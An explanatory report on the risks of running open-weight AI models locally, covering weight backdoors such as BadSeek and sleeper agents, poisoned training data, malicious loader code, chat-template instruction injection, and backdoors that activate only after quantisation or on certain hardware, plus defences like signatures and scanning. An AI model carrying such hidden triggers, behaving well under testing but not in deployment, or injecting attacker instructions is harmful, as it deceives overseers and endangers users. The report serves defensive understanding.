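# Can Model Weights from an Untrusted Developer Be Unsafe Even When Run Locally?

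## What does running a model on your own machines protect against?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Most of the download is weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. A company can send its text to a hosting service, often the developer's own, or it can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep its text there. Privacy is a large part of the appeal of running a model locally. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, security, control and cost among the reasons for adoption.

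Running a model locally keeps prompts private. The developer never receives them, so it cannot log them, lose them in a breach or hand them to a government. It also cannot swap in a different model. But running the model locally does not change what it learned in training. If the developer, or anyone else who handled the weights, trained the model to misbehave under a particular condition, the local copy will misbehave under that condition too.

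*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a backdoored model that a programmer built as a small demonstration in early 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had just become popular, and many people believed it posed little risk to anyone who ran it offline. The programmer took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and retrained only its first layer. BadSeek writes code much as the original does, but when it produces a web page, it adds a line that loads a script from a domain the programmer chose. In a second demonstration, the model screened emails for fraud and passed any message from the same domain, however malicious. The training used fewer than 100 example prompts and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

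BadSeek is one person's weekend project on a fairly small model, and the write-up gives examples instead of measured success rates. It is good evidence that planting such a behaviour takes few resources, but there is no evidence here that anyone has done it to a widely used model. BadSeek's maker says nobody knows whether DeepSeek R1 contains anything similar.

### Three sources of risk

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* distinguishes three ways an untrusted model can harm its user: through the hosting service, the code and files around the weights, and behaviour stored in the weights.

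Of the three risks, most people have in mind the one from the hosting service: whoever runs the server can read and keep everything users send. Running the model locally removes this risk but not the other two.

Weights are numbers that can't run on their own, so a download often includes software to load them and do the arithmetic, along with settings and templates. Malicious code in any of these files can attack the computer that opens them. Running the model locally, if anything, increases this risk, because the files execute on the company's own machine. Microsoft, in its work on detecting tampered models, treats this as a familiar security problem for which malware scanners are the first line of defence.

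A malware scanner cannot detect harmful behaviour stored in the weights, because there is no malicious code to find. The model has learned to respond in a certain way to a certain input, and it does so with the same arithmetic it uses for every other response. Disconnecting the machine from the internet helps only partly. An isolated copy of BadSeek could not contact anyone, but an employee who copied a web page it generated onto the company's public site would publish the planted script too.

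The developer of a hosted model can repair or withdraw it for everyone at once if it turns out to be harmful, but running a model locally gives up this protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. If someone discovered a planted behaviour in a popular open model, each owner would have to hear about it and act separately.

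### Weights, fine-tuning and agents

A language model processes text as a series of short pieces called tokens. It uses these tokens and its weights, which are numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the weights by training, in which they run the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so the file of weights contains no rules to read.

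Most models in practical use have gone through several rounds of training. After the first, very broad round, developers continue with a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want, such as polite answers or working code. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is the base model. Developers can fine-tune the base model's own weights, or leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small extra set of numbers that the software combines with the base model when it runs. Adapters are popular because they take little computing power to train and are quick to download. They deserve the same suspicion as a full set of weights because they change behaviour in the same way.

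On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, so that its output can run commands, read files or send requests. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that specifies the tool and what to do with it. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as new input. A command to delete a folder has no effect when a chatbot writes it in a reply, but when an agent issues it as a tool call, the software may well delete the folder if it does not ask a person first.

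### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model to appear only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. What the model then does is called the payload. In BadSeek's email demonstration, the trigger is the sender's domain and the payload is the verdict "safe".

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a harmless example. A small model correctly answers questions about capital cities, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then fine-tunes it on data in which a fraction of the questions begin with "Quartz ledger:" and are answered with whatever the user suggested. These poisoned examples pair a trigger (the phrase) with a payload (agreeing with the user). Afterwards, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima, unless the question starts with the phrase,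 in which case it answers Quito. A tester who did not know the phrase would have to guess it to see this behavior.

The same idea has a compact formal version. Call a rule that gives the probability of each output $y$ for an input $x$ a policy. A model with a backdoor then combines two policies:

$$
p(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
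\end{cases}
$$

Here $T$ is the trigger, $p_b$ is the baseline policy (how the model behaves on ordinary inputs) and $p_t$ is the policy that delivers the payload. A sleeper agent is a model that follows $p_b$ throughout testing and whose maker expects $T$ to appear only in deployment. Microsoft connects the term with experiments at the AI company Anthropic.

The formula's "$T \in x$" is a simplification. A trigger can be any recognisable property of the input, such as a date, a topic or the kind of person who is writing, not just a fixed string of characters. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack that scatters pieces of the trigger across a conversation, and another in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, which is not part of $x$ at all. An exact match isn't always needed either, since Microsoft's researchers found that fragments of a trigger phrase often set off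 the payload.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

$$
\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the payload}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}
$$

$$
\text{false trigger rate} = \frac{\text{ordinary inputs that produce the payload}}{\text{all ordinary inputs tested}}
$$

Suppose a researcher who knows the trigger tries 1,000 prompts that contain it and sees the payload 950 times, then tries 5,000 ordinary prompts and sees it 10 times. The attack success rate is 95% and the false trigger rate is 0.2%. Even that false trigger rate would probably expose the attacker. If a company sends the model 100,000 prompts a month, 20 of which contain the trigger, the payload would appear about 19 times because of the trigger and about 200 times without it. The attacker would need a false trigger rate of 1 in 100,000 to reduce the stray payloads to roughly one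 a month.

Many papers report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, instead of the false trigger rate. Clean accuracy is a weaker measure of stealth because a model can misfire occasionally without visibly lowering its average score. In the capital-cities work, a successful backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The roughly 12% of ordinary answers that are wrong anyway also make misfires harder to notice. BadSeek's maker makes a similar point about code, where a planted flaw and an honest mistake can look the same.

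### Who could plant one

Open-weight models tend to pass through many hands, often in different countries. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor and harder to work out afterwards who is responsible. Four kinds of actor matter here, and each controls different things.

The original laboratory controls the training data, the training procedure, the tests before release and the documentation. It can plant a behaviour at any stage, check that the behaviour stays hidden, and publish only the finished model. A single employee could also do this without their colleagues knowing.

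A fine-tuner starts from somebody else's weights and controls the training that follows, including the added examples and the training settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) counts those settings among the attacker's choices. The fine-tuner may be a stranger on a model-sharing site or a contractor the company pays to do its training. BadSeek belongs in this category. Even an honest fine-tuner cannot vouch for the base model and may pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

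Repackagers take a finished model and make it easier to run. Much of this work is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. A repackager has no reason to train the model, but controls every number in the file that the user downloads, along with the templates and settings beside it. Because quantisation changes the numbers anyway, a difference from the original does not look suspicious. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main site for sharing open models, found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups concentrated on quantising, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised versions, alongside Alibaba and Google as one of the largest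 sources of derivative models. Nobody has accused Unsloth of anything, but many users who think they are trusting only Alibaba or Google are also trusting whoever converted the file.

An outsider who poisons training data has the least control over the model. This person edits or publishes web pages and hopes that a laboratory will collect them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who hides dangerous instructions in many online versions of a Swiss recipe, so that a later request for the recipe brings up the instructions. The outsider does not choose the training settings, cannot stop the laboratory from filtering out the pages, and cannot test the model before release. But this is the only route that works through an honest developer, so a company can be right to trust the laboratory and still receive a poisoned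 model.

None of the four needs access to the company's computers later. The trigger can arrive in an email, a web page or a customer's document, or the attacker can pick a condition, such as a date, that will occur on its own.

### Why the weights' history is hard to check

The weights contain no record of which of these people did what. Training condenses a vast body of text into a fixed set of numbers, and no known method reverses that process. Models with very different training histories can behave alike on every prompt anyone thinks to try. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that a download matches what the publisher uploaded, but it doesn't show how the publisher made it. BadSeek's maker points out that analysts can decompile ordinary malware into something close to readable source code, but have no equivalent method for weights.

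Comparing a model with an earlier version can show that it changed without showing what the changes do. When BadSeek's maker plotted the differences between a clean model and a backdoored one, nothing in the plot indicated what the changes did. The comparison also requires a clean version. A fine-tuned model usually has a public base model, but a laboratory that planted a backdoor itself may never have released any other version.

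Publishing the training data would help a lot. Outsiders could search it for poisoned examples, and someone with enough money could repeat the training and compare the results. Ai2 (2026), an American non-profit research institute, publishes its data with its weights. Most open-weight developers do not, which is why "open-weight" does not quite mean "open-source". Some doubt would remain even then, because outsiders would have to trust that the published data is complete. BadSeek needed fewer than 100 examples, and nobody would notice their absence from a collection of billions of documents.

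### How widely people use open-weight models

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article on the company's autumn survey, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Chinese families such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek account for most of the top models by popularity. The leading open models reach a given benchmark score two to five months after the best closed ones. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering by agents, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top-scoring model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Claude Fable 5. Open models are much further behind in scientific research, but a company could reasonably choose one for everyday coding.

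Download counts point the same way. *The ATOM Report* (2026) dates the moment when Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads to the summer of 2025, and puts the gap at more than 400 million by March 2026. By mid-August 2026 Hugging Face had counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models that year, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, as reported in CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). (Alibaba's own figure of over 3 billion also includes other sites.)

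These numbers overstate deliberate use because automated systems repeatedly download the same small models. Models with fewer than a billion weights make up 83% of all downloads for which the size is known, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). People mostly don't build capable agents on models that small. Research papers are probably a better sign of deliberate use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use among papers that used a single model family, with Qwen alone at 49.9%.

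Companies are making the same choice in their products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a congressional report from November 2026 that names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, as having used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The report recommends barring such models from federal contract work, but a rule based on the publisher's nationality would miss many models derived from Chinese ones. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer survey, most of the American open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise converted versions of Chinese models. The report also recommends an "AI bill of materials", which would address this problem better, provided that it lists the base model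 and everyone who has modified it since.

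## Can the downloaded files do harm apart from what the model has learned?

Yes, the files can do harm at several points between the download and the model's first answer. When a company downloads a model to answer staff questions, its software fetches a folder that contains the weights, a configuration file, a chat template and sometimes Python code. A loading program reads the weights into memory and may quantise them. When an employee types a question, the template arranges it into the text that the model reads. An attacker can interfere at most of these steps without training the model. The later steps also matter for behaviour that is in the weights, because some backdoors stay inactive in the copy that the company tests and appear in the copy that it runs.

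### Code that runs on loading

Older model files often use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to a function. Whoever made the file chooses the function, so loading a malicious pickle file can run a command on the computer before the model processes any text. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel give the example of a file that opens a reverse shell, a connection through which a remote attacker can type commands.

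The safetensors format avoids this problem because it has no place for commands that the loader would run. A header at the start of the file lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. A bug in the loader could still cause harm, as with any file format.

Someone can still hide a program among the numbers. Verma and Patel describe EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights with little effect on performance. The malware does nothing until another program extracts and starts it. A safetensors file could contain it, but loading the file would not run it.

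Safetensors protects only the weights, though. Loading libraries already include code for the common model architectures, but a developer with a new architecture may put Python code for it in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on an option named `trust_remote_code`, a step that the instructions for new models often include. The code then runs with the user's permissions, even if the weight file is safe. A company that needs such code should read it first and then download that exact version, because the publisher can change the repository afterwards.

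People do upload malicious files. Verma and Patel cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. Some of these may be test files, since researchers also upload poisoned models to test whether scanners detect them. But Verma and Patel also list a 2024 case, also from JFrog, in which malicious uploads compromised developers' environments. Supporting software can also be malicious. In 2022 someone published a fake version of torchtriton, a package that the machine-learning library PyTorch depends on, and it sent out data from the machines it was installed on.

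Malware scanners are good at finding this kind of problem, but a company can't assume that somebody has already scanned the model it wants. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) mentions a scanning service for "high-visibility models" in Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue. Users of lesser-known models may need to run a scan themselves.

Some file formats also store the model's computational graph, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor to this graph to bypass the model's safeguards. The added operations are arithmetic, like the rest of the graph, so a malware scanner has little to detect, and checking only the weights could miss them.

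### Hidden instructions in the chat template

A chat model receives the user's conversation as one long text. A small program called the chat template produces this text at every request, adding markers to show which parts came from the user, the model and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions). In GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, a single file contains both the weights and the template. The template is written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops.

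A template can attack the computer directly if the software that runs it doesn't restrict what it can do. In 2024 a security researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, allowed templates to run arbitrary code. Its maintainers fixed this by restricting what templates can do. A malicious template can still do harm within those restrictions, because templates normally write part of the prompt.

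Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how much harm an altered template can do. (They presented an earlier version, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.) They added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing models and left the weights alone. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the new lines put the attacker's instruction at the top of the prompt, above the company's own. Otherwise the template produced exactly the same text as before, so the model's behaviour didn't change at all. An attacker usually can't guarantee that with a trained backdoor.

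The team tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase, on 500 inputs per condition. In the first experiment, the inputs were factual questions, the trigger phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the altered template and the phrase together, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other conditions, it changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Under the triggered template, accuracy was highest for the Qwen models, at 25%, and lowest for GPT-OSS, at 4%. The mistakes were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, a model correctly answered the priesthood with the original template but answered medicine with the triggered one.

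In the second experiment, the trigger phrase was "include references if relevant", and the payload was a link to an address the attacker controls. On average, the models included a visible link in 90% of triggered replies, a link hidden in an HTML comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. (The abstract's figure of more than 80% fits only the first two.) The models never included the link in the other conditions. The results changed little when the team repeated the tests on three of the models using four programs to run them. This makes sense because each program runs the same template.

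The models were working as trained when they followed the instruction at the top of their prompt, and the models that follow instructions best tended to be the easiest to exploit. With agents, the instruction can lead to actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, a triggered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Qwen3-8B did so in only 19%, often failing because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. AgentDojo's own defence, which marks text from outside sources so that the model can treat it as untrusted, made no measurable difference, because the malicious text arrives in the system prompt, which the defence doesn't mark.

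The team also uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face. The site's scanners look for malware, unsafe pickle files and known software vulnerabilities. They raised no warning because none of them checks whether a plain-text template contains hostile instructions. When the team published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix.

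Pillar Security, where Fogel works, sells a product that detects such templates, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. But the research code is public, the mechanism is simple, and *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same basic attack, in which the template inserts a backdoor instruction into the system prompt. Nobody knows how often real attackers do this, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) leaves open how many tampered templates are in circulation.

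A template is readable text, so a company can compare the one in its download with the one that the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they doubt that it would work at scale, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and it would flag every such change. That is a real problem for a site that scans every upload, but a much smaller one for a company checking a single model, where an engineer can read the lines that differ and reject any that they can't explain. Even a large site might be able to review its templates, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which a small team could read.

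### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Companies often test one version of a model and run another, usually a quantised one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can make a language model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantised.

The attack is possible because quantisation is a form of rounding. If the permitted values are 0, 0.5 and 1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5. More generally, if $a_{j-1}$, $a_j$ and $a_{j+1}$ are neighbouring permitted values, a weight $w$ becomes $a_j$ whenever

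$$
\frac{a_{j-1}+a_j}{2} < w < \frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2}
$$

Many full-precision models round to the same quantised model. Egashira and colleagues started with a quantised model that misbehaves and searched for a full-precision model that rounds to it but behaves well. Such a model isn't guaranteed to exist, but they found one in every scenario they tried.

One of the models tested was StarCoder-3b, a small coding model. On prompts that invite four common kinds of vulnerability, the original wrote secure code 70.5% of the time. The tampered version did so 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time after quantisation to 8 bits. A company that compared security scores at full precision would therefore have preferred the tampered model. A test of general coding ability would not have revealed the tampering either, since the tampered model solved 19.8% of the problems on a standard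 coding test after quantisation, compared with 20.2% for the original.

The 2024 attack worked on simple rounding methods that users apply themselves. GGUF uses more complicated methods, but *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to three models and nine GGUF quantisation types. The full-precision and quantised versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

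These attacks are alarming for anyone who tests only the full-precision model. But the payload needs no trigger in the prompt, so it shows up all the time in the quantised copy. Running the same security test on the quantised StarCoder would reveal the problem at once.

An attacker can make detection harder by also requiring a trigger, because a tester would then need both the right precision and the right trigger. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, built agents that make a malicious tool call only if someone has quantised the model and the input contains the trigger. At full precision, the malicious call never appeared, even on triggered inputs. After quantisation with whichever format suited the attack best, it appeared on 76% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and the task. The researchers also loaded the same file into two services. The service that ran the model at 16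 bits behaved normally, but the one that quantised it to 4 bits made the malicious call on every probe.

Several groups have tried to repair quantised models. According to *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), two of the earlier methods choose their settings by measuring how often the attack still succeeds. A user who doesn't know what the attack is cannot do this. The paper's own method compares the full-precision and quantised calculations on harmless text, finds where they differ most and restores the full-precision result there. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, a tampered model complied with 88% of harmful requests after quantisation. The full repair reduced this to zero, and a version that needs only about 3% more memory reduced it to 2.4%. However, the main tests covered only models with 3 billion weights or fewer. The method also needs a full-precision copy that behaves well, so it cannot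 help a company that has only a quantised file from a stranger, or one whose full-precision model already carries an ordinary backdoor.

### Other changes between testing and use

The hardware can matter even when the precision stays the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, which produces small numerical differences characteristic of each platform.

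*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a way of training Qwen3-4B to recognise that signature. The model wrote code with exploitable vulnerabilities on a chosen platform and otherwise behaved harmlessly. The targets included NVIDIA and Google chips and cloud processors from Amazon and Alibaba. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) tested identical weights on two machines. The planted behaviour stayed dormant on an NVIDIA graphics processor but ran a shell command on Apple Silicon. Both are demonstrations, and attacks like these are probably more fragile than those that rely on quantisation, since a software update can change the order of the arithmetic. Still, a model that appears safe when tested on one kind of machine, such as a laptop, may be unsafe on another, such as a rented server.

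A company may also fine-tune the model on its own documents. In the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), mentioned earlier, fine-tuning activates the payload, so the company could test the download thoroughly, find nothing, and then trigger the attack through its own training. Tampered base weights can also make a model memorise private examples from later fine-tuning, which someone who can query the finished model can then extract. For both reasons, a clean test result for the base model doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is safe.

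### BadEngram

Some recent models store some of their learned information in a large lookup table. For each short sequence of tokens, the model fetches values from the table, and a small set of additional weights controls how these values affect the rest of the computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek proposed one such design, called Engram. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights, uses a related design.

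*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the chat-template study, shows that these additional weights can hold a backdoor on their own. The team retrained six blocks of them in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, totalling 0.019% of the model, and left everything else unchanged, including the table. They then tested the altered model on two standard sets of harmful requests, written in a form meant to get around refusals. It gave real help in 47.8% and 64.0% of cases when the trigger was present, and in 0.9% and 0% without it. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

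This is a trained backdoor like those in the previous section, and its success rate of around half is not especially high, but its location is new. Under DeepSeek's proposal, a developer could distribute the memory component separately from the main weights. Someone who replaced that component could change the model's behaviour while the main file still matched its published checksum. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory is in the same files as everything else, so checking every file would expose the change, but checking only the lookup table would not.

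### Hashes and signatures

Comparing a file's checksum, or hash, with the published one reveals a change to even a single weight. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher signs a list of every file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *BadEngram* presents a checker of this kind for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which accepted the original, rejected the altered version, and identified the six changed blocks.

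A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved these exact files, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. If BadSeek's maker had signed BadSeek, the signature would be valid and the model would still add the planted script to every web page. An attacker who steals the key, or who gets into the publisher's systems before the signing, can also get a valid signature for a poisoned model.

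Signatures are still worth having because they reduce the number of people a company has to trust. A dishonest mirror site or repackager can't alter a signed model's files unnoticed. But Verma and Patel report that publishers rarely sign models, that few users or platforms enforce checksums, and that a signature doesn't always cover the weights.

A laboratory's signature on its original model doesn't cover a quantised copy made by a community account. A company can avoid trusting that account by downloading the signed original and quantising it itself. The publisher could have designed the original to become harmful when quantised, which is a good reason to test the result. Quantising in-house is probably still the better option for most companies, because they have one fewer party to trust and keep a full-precision copy for comparison.

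Ordinary software security can therefore address much of this risk. Using safetensors and refusing to run unread code largely prevent attacks during loading, signed hashes expose later tampering, and an engineer can read a template in a few minutes. The company should test the model with the exact files, template, precision, software and hardware it will use, and repeat the tests after any change. Limiting the model's network access and credentials can contain some of the harm from anything these measures miss. But if the publisher trained a backdoor into the model before signing it, a trigger can still activate it even when every file is genuine and every setting is correct.

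## How is a hidden trigger trained into a model, and does later training remove it?

An attacker can plant a backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the answers in the training examples more probable, whatever those answers happen to be. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write this as a search for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$
-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,D_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\,D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)
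$$

Here $D_{\text{clean}}$ contains ordinary prompts with normal answers, and $D_{\text{poison}}$ contains the poisoned examples. The formula treats both sets the same way. Since only the poisoned prompts contain the trigger, the model can fit both sets by giving the payload when the trigger is present and a normal answer otherwise.

A toy model with just two weights, $b$ and $w$, shows how this happens. Let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probability of the payload be

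$$
p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wt)}}
$$

Clean examples push $b$ down, and poisoned examples push $b+w$ up. If training ends with $b=-7$ and $w=10$, the payload appears on 0.09% of ordinary prompts and 95% of triggered ones. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs clean examples as well as poisoned ones, because without the clean ones nothing would hold $b$ down and the payload would appear on ordinary prompts too.

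The toy model also shows why a backdoor can survive a lot of ordinary training. A single example changes $w$ in proportion to $(p-z)t$, where $z$ is 1 if the example teaches the payload and 0 otherwise. For a clean example, $t$ is 0, so $w$ doesn't change, no matter how many clean examples there are. In real models, the same weights serve many behaviours, so clean training disturbs the trigger's effect somewhat. But the toy model is a good first guide to the experiments below.

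### What can serve as a trigger

Some triggers need an attacker to deliver them, while others turn up in ordinary use.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Would a user meet it by accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Three invented Latin-sounding words | Almost never |
| Date | A prompt that gives the year as 2024 | Yes, once the date arrives |
| Recent news | Headlines from after the model's training | Yes, in any work that involves current events |
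| Topic | Questions about a particular politician | Yes, if their work touches on it |
| Style or grammar | A request in Shakespearean English | Occasionally |
| Speaker | One person's voice | Only that person, but whenever they speak |
| Combination of words | "Bank" and "robbery" in the same conversation | Rarely, unless the words belong together |

A fixed string is the easiest trigger to study and the least likely to go off by mistake, but the attacker needs someone to put it in the prompt. A date trigger avoids this problem because many products already include the current date in the system prompt.

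Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Nobody can test a new model on headlines that don't exist yet, but users will supply them within weeks of release. A company that downloads the model a year later can test it on a year's worth of real news. These backdoors were also easier to remove with ordinary safety fine-tuning than simpler ones, at least in the fairly small models tested.

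When the trigger is a topic, the user may never notice that anything happened. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the model answers questions about a chosen subject, such as Joe Biden, as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt. The answer could be slanted but look like an ordinary opinion. The paper also describes attacks that need several trigger words at once, which makes accidental activation much rarer. In one, poisoning 3% of the training data gave a 100% attack success rate on Llama-7B, and the payload appeared only when every trigger word was present.

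*You Are the Trigger* used the actor Judi Dench's voice as a trigger. The researchers first trained the models to tell speakers apart, because a model can react only to something it can detect. To train in the trigger, they used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. NVIDIA's speech-recognition model Parakeet then transcribed 97% of her clips from other recording sessions as "I am hacked", and almost never did this for other speakers. The trigger was less selective in other models. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B produced the payload on about a quarter of the clips in one ordinary benchmark, which any tester would notice.

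Agents have more possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds the name of a connected tool, the agent's permissions, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. These depend on the software around the model, so a tester who tries the model in a plain chat window may never produce them.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

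The number of poisoned examples needed matters more for an outsider who poisons web pages than for a laboratory or fine-tuner, which can add as many as it likes. Earlier researchers assumed that the outsider had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would mean an enormous number of pages for a large model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the larger models got far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger keyword, then a gibberish payload of several hundred random tokens.

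They measured success by perplexity, a standard measure of how hard a text is to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)
$$

A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the output became visibly incoherent. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

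Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller. In a separate experiment, the team continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on data containing a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

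In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed also did not depend much on the size of the dataset. It took between 50 and 90 to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

In the toy model, clean examples without the trigger do little to undo what the model learned from poisoned ones, which may be why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. The spacing of poisoned examples seems to matter too. When the team packed many of them into the same training step, the model needed more of them to learn the trigger, perhaps because learning it depends on the number of separate adjustments to the weights.

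The 250 web pages in this study made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance and about the simplest payload there is. The result doesn't show that 250 pages can make any model do anything. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safeguards. The study's largest model is also small compared with the leading open models of 2026. Getting the pages into the training data may be the harder part of the attack. The next section covers an experiment that varies the number of poisoned examples for a tool-using agent.

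The poison would have to survive everything the laboratory does afterwards. Souly and colleagues tried a small imitation of safety training, not a realistic version, by fine-tuning the models that switched to German on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought it close to zero in Pythia.

That is encouraging for payloads that safety training already targets, such as answering dangerous questions. A laboratory would be much less likely to train against a payload it had never thought of.

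An untrusted developer can plant the backdoor after its own safety training, so the backdoor only has to survive whatever the user does to the model.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

Much of the concern about backdoors that survive further training goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024). The team, mostly at Anthropic, built backdoored models and tested whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors.

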